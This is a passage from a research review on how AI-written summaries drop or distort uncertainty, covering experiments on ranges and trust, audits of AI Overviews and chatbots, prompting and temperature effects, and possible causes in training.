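People may not notice a summary's influence. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment with 278 people, found that both Amazon's AI summaries and ordinary user reviews changed opinions of products, and that negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants preferred the user reviews but often underestimated how much the AI summaries had affected them. Summaries can also alter people's memories of something they have seen for themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026), misleading AI summaries of a video reduced the accuracy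 of viewers' memories from 84% to 45%, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

### Summaries that readers like and understand

AI summaries can also help readers. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training first read three expert-written plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary tailored to those questions. Their average comprehension score was 9.83 with the tailored summaries and 9.03 with the experts' (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39). Scores rose for 27 people and fell for 13.

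Something other than tailoring may explain the improvement. The expert summaries always came first, so practice could have helped, and asking questions is a way of studying. The summaries also differed in length and style. Only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage finished the study, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested. Chan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which readers understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones, even though they rated the two similarly.

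How much readers liked a summary was almost unrelated to how well they understood it (no correlation was stronger than 0.08). They rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine questions about quality, including how faithful they seemed. But in a separate test of five models, tailoring usually made summaries less faithful. GPT-5.2's score for agreement with the source (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.976 without tailoring to between 0.923 and 0.952 with it. Its score for the accuracy of its added explanations fell more, from 0.642 to between 0.488 and 0.537. An LLM judge checked those explanations against only five excerpts from medical papers, so it may have rejected some true ones.

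These results suggest that reader satisfaction is not a reliable measure of how well summaries handle uncertainty. The comprehension test doesn't settle the matter either, because its questions covered the reviews' motivation and results, and Chan and colleagues don't report separately whether readers understood how uncertain those results were.

### Ranges, vague warnings and trust

Experiments on news-like texts address the question more directly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a range makes people trust a number less. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate that 1,484,000 people were out of work in the UK. Another added a minimum of 1,413,000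 and a maximum of 1,555,000. A third gave no range but stated that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales for all three topics together.

| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
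| Number and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the range, but it had no significant effect on trust. The verbal warning lowered trust in both the number and its source. When the researchers pooled four experiments, they found that a range slightly lowered trust in the numbers, by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal warning. The pattern held for immigration figures, a contested subject in Britain, regardless of people's existing views.

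Small differences in format affected trust. In the third experiment, a range in brackets after the estimate didn't significantly reduce trust, but the same range without the estimate did, and so did the estimate followed by "±99,000". Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, even on how certain people thought the number was. The word "around" did no better in the fourth experiment.

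Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with or without the words "range between 10% and 34%". The range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in the people who had produced it. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, included projections of future deaths, since readers might have judged uncertainty about the future differently. The effect of a range was also minimal there.

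These results matter for summaries because when a model drops a range, it often substitutes something vaguer. If it writes "about 17%", readers probably won't realize that the true figure could be twice as high. If it writes only that the figure is uncertain, they are likely to trust it less than if they had seen the range, and they still won't know how far off it could be.

Verbal probabilities have a similar problem. In the lottery experiment by Bodenberger and Thommes, people valued tickets less when they read "likely" than when they read "75%", even if they understood the word as intended. This difference appeared for both medium and high chances of winning, and teaching readers what such words mean would therefore not remove it. The experiment used exact numbers, so it supports writing "75%" instead of "likely" but doesn't show how a range such as "60 to 90%" would compare.

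### Do ranges confuse readers?

Some evidence supports the argument that summaries should leave ranges out because most people can't use them. Even trained researchers often misread confidence intervals. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which a confidence interval around the benefit of breast cancer screening confused less-educated women and lowered their trust. It also reports that 8 to 20% of participants in several studies took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. Kerr and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

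The second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues had a more worrying result. Halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. If readers notice only that there is a range, they learn little more from its two extra numbers than they would from a warning.

But people can respond to the width of a range when they have something to compare it with. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research in which people offered less for a gamble as the range of possible probabilities grew wider. In the experiment on unemployment, each person saw one range and had no way to tell whether 142,000 people was a lot. A summary can supply that comparison. For the invented jobs study, it could add that the ranges are too wide to show whether total employment would rise or fall.

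The other evidence for leaving ranges out is weaker than it looks. The focus groups were small, and the better-educated women in them generally wanted patients to see the interval. In the studies where 8 to 20% of people took the range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, 25 to 49% took it as a sign of honesty and competence. Some loss of trust is also appropriate, because a figure of 17% that could be as low as 10% or as high as 34% warrants less trust than one that researchers know exactly. A summary that keeps trust high by hiding the range misleads its readers.

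Leaving out an uncertainty range can hide the possibility that a reported change didn't happen. In October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues showed readers different versions of a live article on the *BBC News* website, which reported that UK unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. One version added a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, which includes the earlier figure, so unemployment might not have risen. Readers who saw the range thought the number was slightly less certain but trusted it just as much. The researchers didn't ask whether readers still believed that unemployment had risen, even though someone using the article to make a decision would need to know whether it had.

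A summary should keep a range when its two ends would lead to different decisions. The pooled interval from 19 to 84% should stay, because a health ministry might buy a vaccine that prevents 84% of cases and reject one that prevents 19%. For the cholera vaccine trial with an interval from 70 to 81%, a short summary loses little by giving only the estimate of 76%, because the vaccine prevents most cases at either end. Most readers will probably cope with a range if it follows the estimate in brackets.

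No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether people decide differently when an AI summary leaves out a study's range. The experiments on ranges used texts written by researchers and mostly measured trust, while the shopping experiment used AI summaries but measured a change in tone. A direct test could use a study like the jobs study. One group would read that fast adoption may displace 4 to 14% of jobs, another "up to 14%", a third "about 9%", and a fourth the full paper. Everyone would then decide whether to fund a retraining program. If half of one group chose to fund it, detecting a rise to 60% in another would take nearly 400 people per group (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level), far more than the 70 in the shopping experiment.

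## Summaries in everyday use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the source texts and prompts. In everyday use, a company's hidden instructions and a search engine also shape the summary, and many readers never open the source. Researchers can study the combined effect by collecting real products' answers to real questions. But they can't change one thing at a time, so when they find an error, they usually can't tell whether the model, the instructions or the search caused it. They often don't know which model wrote the text either.

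Most studies of real products look for claims that the sources don't support, though a few also record missing context.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results, written by a custom version of its Gemini model. Google reported in 2025 that they had more than 2 billion users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested how well these summaries match the web pages they cite. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, a program collected trending US searches every day and entered them into Google. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 searches, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

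Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the cited pages.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages contradict each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
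| Omitted | No page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

Before rounding, the last three labels add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. About 58% of the overviews contained at least one such claim. ("Omitted" is a confusing name, because the claim is missing from the cited pages and not from the overview.)

The true rate could be much lower. The program didn't read the social media and video pages that made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Some overviews also gave live figures, such as temperatures, which had changed by the time the program fetched the page. Grok seems to have been fairly reliable. When two people rechecked 100 of its verdicts, they overturned only two, both of which had wrongly favored Google.

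The study measured unsupported claims, not lost ranges or conditions. Its instructions to Grok excluded many hedged statements from extraction, giving "The company may benefit in the future" as an example. Grok might therefore not have checked a claim such as "may displace up to 14% of jobs", and if it had, it would probably have labeled the claim clear.

Claims that added certainty could also be labelled "vague", which Xu and colleagues count as supported. One overview stated that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. This was a reasonable guess, but the cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony, along with the show's usual length.

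The sample also contained few summaries of research. More than half of the searches were about sports, and only 74 of the 7,583 overviews were about health. Xu and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could look for cited pages that give a range and check whether the overview repeats both ends of the range.

The study could not be repeated exactly because Google's answers keep changing. Many searches trended on several days, and when the same search produced an overview on two successive occasions, the wording was identical only 0.06% of the time.

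### Audits by broadcasters and fact-checkers

Journalists who know a story can notice what an AI answer leaves out. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organized a large audit, published by the EBU as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. In the BBC's part of the audit, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash, both now old. The models behind Copilot and Perplexity aren't identified in the report.

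The 30 main questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" But the journalists added a request to use their own organization's reporting where possible, which most users wouldn't do. Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to any of the broadcaster's articles, and the added request may have made this problem worse.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources affected 31%, inaccuracy 20% and missing context 14%. An answer counted as having enough context if a non-expert could understand the subject without being misled. Copilot, which tended to write the shortest answers, had significant context problems in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for each of the other assistants.

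Lost ranges and conditions could count as missing context, but the EBU didn't count them separately from other missing facts. Its examples show that these losses happen in real products.

| Assistant | What the source reported | What the assistant reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | A 35% probability that the Myanmar earthquake had killed between 10,000 and 100,000 people | The death toll "could exceed 10,000" |
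| ChatGPT | Of 219 weather disasters, researchers had enough information to study 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those | Climate change intensified 25 of the 219 disasters "analyzed" |
| Copilot | A radio debate between two opposing views | One of the two views |

Gemini's statement follows from the forecast, just as "at least 4%" follows from the invented jobs study, so it would pass a perfect entailment test. ChatGPT's error is more serious because its answer makes it look as if climate change had intensified 11% of the disasters that the researchers studied, when the actual figure was 86%.

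The assistants may have improved since the BBC's first audit, which collected answers in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 6 to 22 percentage points. Significant problems with context fell from 22% to 13%. The improvement is more impressive because the second audit used free versions, while the first used paid versions of at least three of the assistants. However, the organizers had to choose the second audit's questions further in advance, so those questions probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants find difficult. This could explain part of the drop.

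Nobody applied the audit's criteria to news articles, so the audit doesn't show whether assistants leave out more context than journalists do. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work.

No repeat of the audit seems to have appeared in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7% who were using AI assistants for news a year earlier.

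The closest thing to a follow-up comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. One criterion was whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. This is direct evidence that current products drop conditions, although the condition here was a place rather than a scenario. Twenty-two questions are too few to reliably estimate how often chatbots in general do this.

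### A newsletter for doctors

A person checks some AI summaries before anyone relies on them. Trial Files is a free newsletter that has summarized clinical trials for doctors in general internal medicine since June 2023. A program collects abstracts from five leading medical journals, an OpenAI model summarizes them, and a clinician reviews each summary before publication (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, *Trial Files*, 2026). By March 2025, the newsletter had 648 subscribers.

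To test the model, one reviewer compared its summaries of 96 randomly selected abstracts with the originals. The reviewer recorded whether each summary stated certain facts correctly, counting omissions as errors. The table compares a one-line request to summarize the abstract with a longer prompt that specified what to include.

| Fact about the trial | Correct with the short prompt | Correct with the longer prompt |
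|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Phase of the trial | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Blinding (who knew which treatment each patient received) | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Groups compared | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Type of patient | 91.7% | 97.9% |

Four of the 96 summaries (4.2%) contained information that wasn't in the abstract. In a later check of 30 summaries from September and October 2025, one gave the wrong number of participants, two misreported the comparison treatment and one misreported the primary outcome. This check counted only false or unsupported statements, not omissions. Because it covered only 30 summaries, a type of error it didn't find could still occur in up to about 10% of summaries.

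Neither check covered effect sizes, confidence intervals or side effects. A summary could apparently get full marks without showing doctors how much a treatment helped or how uncertain the benefit was. With the short prompt, more than half of the summaries omitted the number of participants or got it wrong, although this number is a basic guide to how precise a trial's result can be. If models handle confidence intervals similarly, ordinary summaries probably omit many of them.

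It isn't clear how far these results apply to current models, or even which models they describe. The paper states that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct wrote all the summaries between June 2023 and March 2025, but then lists three successive models for that period, the newest of which was GPT-4o mini. Zorcic and colleagues also don't report how often the clinicians corrected a summary, so the published versions may have been better than those tested.

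In a survey, 43 subscribers gave the newsletter an average of 4.7 out of 5, and 42 of them agreed that its summaries were comprehensive and included the key information. But the respondents were only about 7% of subscribers, and they may not have known what the summaries left out.

According to the paper's abstract, all respondents agreed that the newsletter made it easier to keep up with new trials, but the full results show that one was neutral. A newsletter that works only from abstracts, as Trial Files does, could repeat this small overstatement.

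### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

People also use AI to write and edit the papers that others later summarize. If the AI removes hedges, a summary can match the abstract and still sound more certain than the authors' first draft. The main evidence comes from *SciZoom*, which compared 16,754 papers submitted to four machine-learning conferences before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with 28,192 submitted afterwards. It found less hedging in the later abstracts.

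| Words counted | Before, per 1,000 words | After, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" | 1.88 | 1.45 |
| Assertive words, such as "show", "prove" and "outperform" | 9.29 | 9.25 |

Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so hedges fell from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Hedging fell by 31% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from both periods, so a change in the mix of conferences can't explain the whole fall.

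The timing fits AI-assisted writing, and so does the direction, because most models in the rewriting experiments raised certainty more often than they lowered it. *SciZoom* adds that if scientists had simply started to prefer bolder claims, assertive words should have become more common too. This argument is fairly weak, because changing "may improve" to "improves" makes a claim bolder without adding any of the assertive words on the list. Either a person or a language model could make this change.

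AI editing would also need a very large effect to explain the whole fall. *SciZoom* cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied here and the other abstracts hadn't changed, the modified ones would need to have lost practically all their hedges to produce a 22.8% fall overall. AI use may well have been higher in machine learning, and many of the papers are from 2025. But even if models had modified half the abstracts, those would need to have lost about 46% of their hedges.

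The full papers also became 48% longer over the same period, so some authors may have had more evidence and less reason to hedge. Research topics changed too, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* reports that hedging increased in medical preprints, so any effect of AI probably differs between fields.

Counting words doesn't measure faithfulness, because it doesn't compare an abstract with the results it describes and can't detect a lost range or scenario condition. Researchers could learn more by asking authors for drafts from before and after AI editing, then checking whether the editing kept each hedge, range and condition.

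## Prompts, sampling settings and selection among drafts

Chatbot users can't retrain the model, but they can change their request. Developers can also change how randomly the model picks its words, or have it write several drafts and keep the best one. All of these take little effort. The context prompt for company filings helped, but in other tests some obvious requests did little or even made summaries worse.

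### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. The first only asked for a summary. The second, a "systematic" prompt, told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 had one.

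| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Overall, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a broad conclusion to 1.90 times those with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions nearly doubled, while Claude's fell slightly. The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall, though it seems to have led to fewer broad conclusions from LLaMA and more from DeepSeek.

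Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they stress that this is untested. Length could also explain the result. A summary counts as broad if it contains even one broad claim, so a longer summary has more chances to include one, and the analysis didn't adjust for length.

The study also didn't count inaccuracies, so the accuracy prompt may have reduced other errors. But the result does show that asking a model to be accurate won't necessarily stop it from widening the conclusion.

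Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could add a hidden instruction to every request telling the model to report results in the past tense, but they didn't test this. It would almost certainly improve results on their own measure, but an instruction to state who took part in a study and for how long would probably help lay readers more.

### Asking the model to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues added three short instructions to their prompts for research findings, one after another: preserve the meaning of the original text, "Do not hallucinate", and preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three, the share of rewrites that changed certainty, averaged across the five models, fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting.

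The certainty instruction had the clearest effect on exaggeration. The share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the source was 26.7% with the original prompt, 25.8% with the first instruction added, 24.6% with two and 19.4% with all three. "Do not hallucinate" resembles the accuracy prompt that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee, but it did no harm here. This counts against a general rule that telling a model to avoid an error makes that error more common.

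With all three instructions, models raised and lowered certainty about equally often when paraphrasing. This balance describes the whole set of paraphrases, and an error in one sentence doesn't correct an error in another. The published percentages imply that, out of 100 paraphrases, about 27 were too certain and 24 too cautious without the instructions, compared with about 19 and 21 with them. The overall tilt towards certainty was gone, but about 40 of the 100 still differed from their source.

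A likely reason is that a general instruction makes the model more careful overall without making it check each sentence. To paraphrase "these results suggest" without changing its certainty, a model has to detect the phrase and replace it with an equally strong one. The paraphrasing prompt also included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which ruled out the safest option of keeping the original wording.

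Some of the remaining 40% is noise from the LLM judge. With the rough correction for its errors used earlier, the final rates would be about 33% for paraphrases and 35% for news, down from about 46% and 63% before the instructions. The instructions seem to have removed most of the extra distortion that came from writing like a journalist, since news rewriting ended up hardly worse than paraphrasing.

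### A guarded prompt for clinical notes

Du and colleagues tested a longer set of instructions in their clinical benchmark. Their guarded prompt instructed models to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep the original level of detail as far as possible. It also included the instruction "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

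The table compares it with the basic prompt. The figures are percentages of the medical findings that the model's text retained.

| Model and task | Uncertainty kept, basic | Uncertainty kept, guarded | Made definite, basic | Made definite, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43 | 63 | 42 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46 | 63 | 38 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44 | 56 | 38 | 29 |
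| Claude Haiku 4.5, revision for patients | 34 | 43 | 45 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revision for patients | 39 | 46 | 43 | 37 |
| gpt-oss-120b, revision for patients | 38 | 48 | 43 | 34 |

The prompt helped every model on both tasks, and over-hedging stayed at 2% or less. It also led models to keep more findings. In Claude's summaries, the share of all findings reported with their uncertainty intact rose from 24% to 42%. The prompt helped patients, who are least able to notice a missing hedge, less than it helped clinicians.

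Part of the gain may come from copying. A summarizer told to keep the level of detail will probably write a longer text that stays closer to the source's wording, which makes it more likely to contain the cues that the benchmark detects. Du and colleagues don't report output lengths, so it's unclear how much the prompt would help if summaries had to stay short.

### Repeating part of the source

Another approach is to repeat some of the source in the prompt. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) ran a pilot with six models and eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology. They compared a bare request to summarize with two more detailed requests and four prompts that repeated one or two of the abstract's sentences after the full text. The pilot produced 336 summaries.

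Repeating sentences significantly increased the number of words and phrases that the summaries shared with the abstract. More detailed requests did not significantly improve the match, and asking for a "concise abstract" made the summaries less similar in meaning. Surprisingly, repeating two randomly chosen sentences worked best, with an average similarity score of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for two sentences that a program had selected as important and 0.55 for the bare request. Repeating random sentences even brought the summaries closer to the important sentences than repeating the important ones did.

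Emphasis can't easily explain that. It seems more likely that repetition made the models copy more of the abstract in general. Copying raises the scores, since a summary that reproduced the whole abstract would get full marks, and nobody checked the summaries for errors. The pilot doesn't show that repetition prevents hallucinations or preserves uncertainty. A follow-up experiment could test whether summaries keep both ends of a study's range more often when the prompt repeats the sentence that contains it.

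### Should the temperature be low?

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. The temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model samples according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely candidates more strongly, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

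Researchers disagree about which temperature is better for summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for high-stakes work, because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, is a reduction of about 50 to 88%. If half the summaries at 0.7 had a broad conclusion, about 19% would have one at 0. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion in research findings by 9 to 20%, depending on the model, compared with a temperature of 1. Most of the added distortions made the text sound more certain.

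Both results could be right, because greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable wording, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a model is paraphrasing "the drug may reduce pain" and gives "reduces" a probability of 60% and "may reduce" 40%. At a temperature of 1, it keeps the hedge 40% of the time. At 0.7, it does so about 36% of the time, and at 0, which is greedy decoding, it never does. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would always keep the hedge.

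The two studies also measured different things. Peters and Chin-Yee count tense and ignore hedges, so they treat a change from "may reduce" to "reduced" as narrowing the conclusion, while Belem and colleagues treat it as making the claim more certain. A low temperature could therefore improve one score and worsen the other.

Differences in the tasks and models could matter too. One study used summaries of whole abstracts, and the other used rewrites of single sentences. LLaMA 3.3 70B was in both and had the largest increase in distortion under greedy decoding. However, Peters and Chin-Yee's tables give its results only at temperature 0.7 and include no counts at 0 for any model, so they don't show which models benefited. Running LLaMA 3.3 at both settings and scoring the same summaries with both measures would do much to settle the question.

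Other studies don't settle whether a lower temperature helps. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* found less information distortion at lower temperatures, but it didn't measure certainty. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) got its best scores at a temperature of 0.1, but those scores measure shared words, so a summary could drop a "may" while barely lowering its score. Du and colleagues ran all their models at 0, and the models still turned many hedged findings into definite statements, so a low temperature is clearly not enough on its own. There is currently no good reason to expect it to preserve hedges, though it may keep some conclusions narrower.

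### Choosing among several drafts

If a model keeps the uncertainty in only some of its drafts, a developer can ask for several and have a program select one. Zhao and colleagues did this for quantities in 2020, training a small model to re-rank the list of candidate summaries that summarizers at the time already produced.

The training examples were made automatically by taking real news summaries and replacing quantities with others of the same type from the article, such as one date with another. The small model learned to tell the originals from the altered versions and was right about 80% of the time. After re-ranking, the summary that BART, the strongest of the three summarizers, had originally ranked first stayed first only 17% of the time.

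The evidence that re-ranking made summaries more faithful is weak. Three volunteers compared pairs of summaries that were nearly identical except for one quantity. They all agreed on 19 pairs, preferring the re-ranked summary in 12 and the original in 7. If re-ranking made no difference, a result at least this favorable would occur about 18% of the time. For 21 pairs, at least two volunteers thought the summaries were equally unfaithful, and selection can't help if every draft is wrong. For example, an article reported that a company's shares had fallen by more than 5%, but one draft gave 6% and the other 7%.

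Selecting among drafts can also favor summaries that leave out quantities. Choosing the shortest candidate gave higher precision (the share of a summary's words that also appear in a human-written one) than the new system did. But the shortest candidates from BART contained 0.69 quantities on average, compared with 0.92 for those the system selected.

An LLM judge could now select among drafts, and Belem and colleagues suggest rejecting those that change the source's certainty. They haven't tested this, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If 40% of drafts change the certainty, and the judge rejects 95% of those and 13% of the rest, then out of 100 drafts it would accept about 2 changed ones and 52 faithful ones. Only about 4% of the accepted drafts would therefore change the certainty. If the errors in different drafts were independent, there would be a 96% chance that at least one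 of four drafts passed.

Real results would probably be worse, because a model may get some sentences wrong in every draft and the judge's error rates come from simple test pairs. Researchers would also need a different judge to score the results, since the one that selected the drafts would score its own selections favorably. In the test on company filings, an auditing agent that chose between two drafts did not do significantly better than a good prompt.

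Selecting among drafts also helps little with greedy decoding, because a single model at a temperature of 0 will write much the same draft every time. A judge that compares only certainty can't ensure that the selected summary keeps a range. It would also have to check for both ends of the range, the condition, and the opposing estimate.

### A sample instruction

A prompt can name these things too. The following instruction is for the invented jobs study:

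> Summarize this study in two sentences. Include the 4 to 14% of jobs displaced with fast adoption, the 1 to 5% displaced with slow adoption, and the 3 to 9% added in both cases. Give both ends of each range and say which speed of adoption it assumes. Name the place and period. Keep the study's "may", and don't add any other hedges.

A summary that followed it might read: "In the country studied, fast adoption of the technology may displace 4 to 14% of jobs over ten years, and slow adoption 1 to 5%. In both cases, new tasks may add jobs equal to 3 to 9% of the present total."

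Nobody has tested this instruction, and the summary is an illustration of the intended result, not a model's output. The instruction is specific because models did better when told which uncertainty to keep than when told only to be accurate.

The instruction's main weakness is that whoever writes it must already have read the study and decided what matters. A journal or press office could do that, but most people ask for a summary because they haven't read the source. They could use a general version:

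> For each main result, give both ends of the range, the assumption it depends on, and any estimate that points the other way. If there isn't room for the numbers, leave them all out, but keep the assumption and both directions.

The general prompt leaves the model to find the ranges and decide which estimates belong together, so it will probably fail more often. Anyone can also use the specific prompt as a checklist, by searching the summary for the prompt's six numbers and checking that each is attached to the right result.

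## Causes and training methods

Prompts reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, an instruction to avoid inaccuracies even led to more broad conclusions. Developers can also change the model through training. Which training would help depends partly on why models' summaries lose uncertainty, and there is little evidence on that.

### Why models lose uncertainty

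The main explanations are that models shorten the text, that they imitate news and journal writing, that they strengthen claims they already accept, and that training on human preferences has rewarded decisive answers. Only shortening has direct evidence from summaries. The evidence for the others comes from rewritten sentences and answers to questions.

A model might drop hedges to shorten a summary. Belem and colleagues tested this on single sentences by adjusting for changes in length and comparing texts of matched length. Differences in length did not fully explain the rise in certainty. This makes sense, because replacing "may" with "will" saves no space. Length probably matters more for numbers and conditions, because the shorter summaries of clinical trials usually left out statistical significance. But longer summaries of company filings still changed many investment judgments.

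Models could also have learned to write confidently from their training texts. The two models that changed certainty most often when rewriting news, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also adopted phrases typical of science journalism. GPT-5.4 nano, which changed certainty least often, mostly kept the source's wording. This can't be the whole explanation, because models also changed the certainty of sentences they were only paraphrasing.

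The lower rates for X-ray sentences fit the same explanation, because radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt. But Belem and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a scientific finding is a general claim that may also appear in a model's training data in more confident wording, whereas an X-ray report describes one patient. Comparing old findings with findings published after a model's training ended could help separate these explanations. If familiarity is the cause, models should distort the new findings less.

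The evidence that training texts were at fault is clearer for older summarizers. Many of them learned from XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as its summary. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 500 of these summaries, which found that 73.1% contained information missing from the rest of the article. A model that imitated them well would have learned to invent details. However, this explains unsupported facts better than it explains lost hedges.

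If a model changed the certainty of claims because of its own beliefs, it would strengthen claims it accepts and weaken claims it doubts. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported or opposed each research finding, and how strongly. The answers had almost no relationship to the changes in certainty (a correlation of about −0.1). This is evidence against belief as the main cause, at least for single sentences, but it doesn't rule belief out. Published findings are mostly plausible, and if the models agreed with nearly all of them, there would have been little variation to measure.

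### Do people prefer decisive answers?

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against hedging at each stage. All the models they tested are now very old.

One study compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after preference training. When asked to answer questions and express their certainty, the earlier versions used more phrases like "I'm not sure" than phrases like "I'm certain". The later versions used more phrases expressing certainty than uncertainty.

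The researchers then had a public reward model score the beginnings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain beginnings, such as "It's", averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. The model therefore gave no bonus for emphatic confidence, but it penalized doubt heavily.

The human choices used to train that reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the answers people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Some of this gap could be reasonable, because answers containing "I'm not sure" may be wrong more often, and people may have been rejecting the errors. One of the four datasets contained summaries, but the paper gives no separate result for it.

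Preference training is a plausible cause of dropped hedges, but these experiments examined how models express doubt about their own answers. Hedges in a summary express the researchers' doubt, and a model could learn to avoid "I think it's Nairobi" without learning to delete a researcher's "may". Belem and colleagues therefore treat preference training as an open hypothesis. A direct test would give one model the same rewriting tasks before and after preference training.

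Some newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, add doubt. Liao and colleagues found that when asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6 Astra still added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as when asked for one that would hold up under review. This doesn't fit the idea that training always favors decisiveness, though the study can't show which part of training was responsible.

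### Rewarding support from the source

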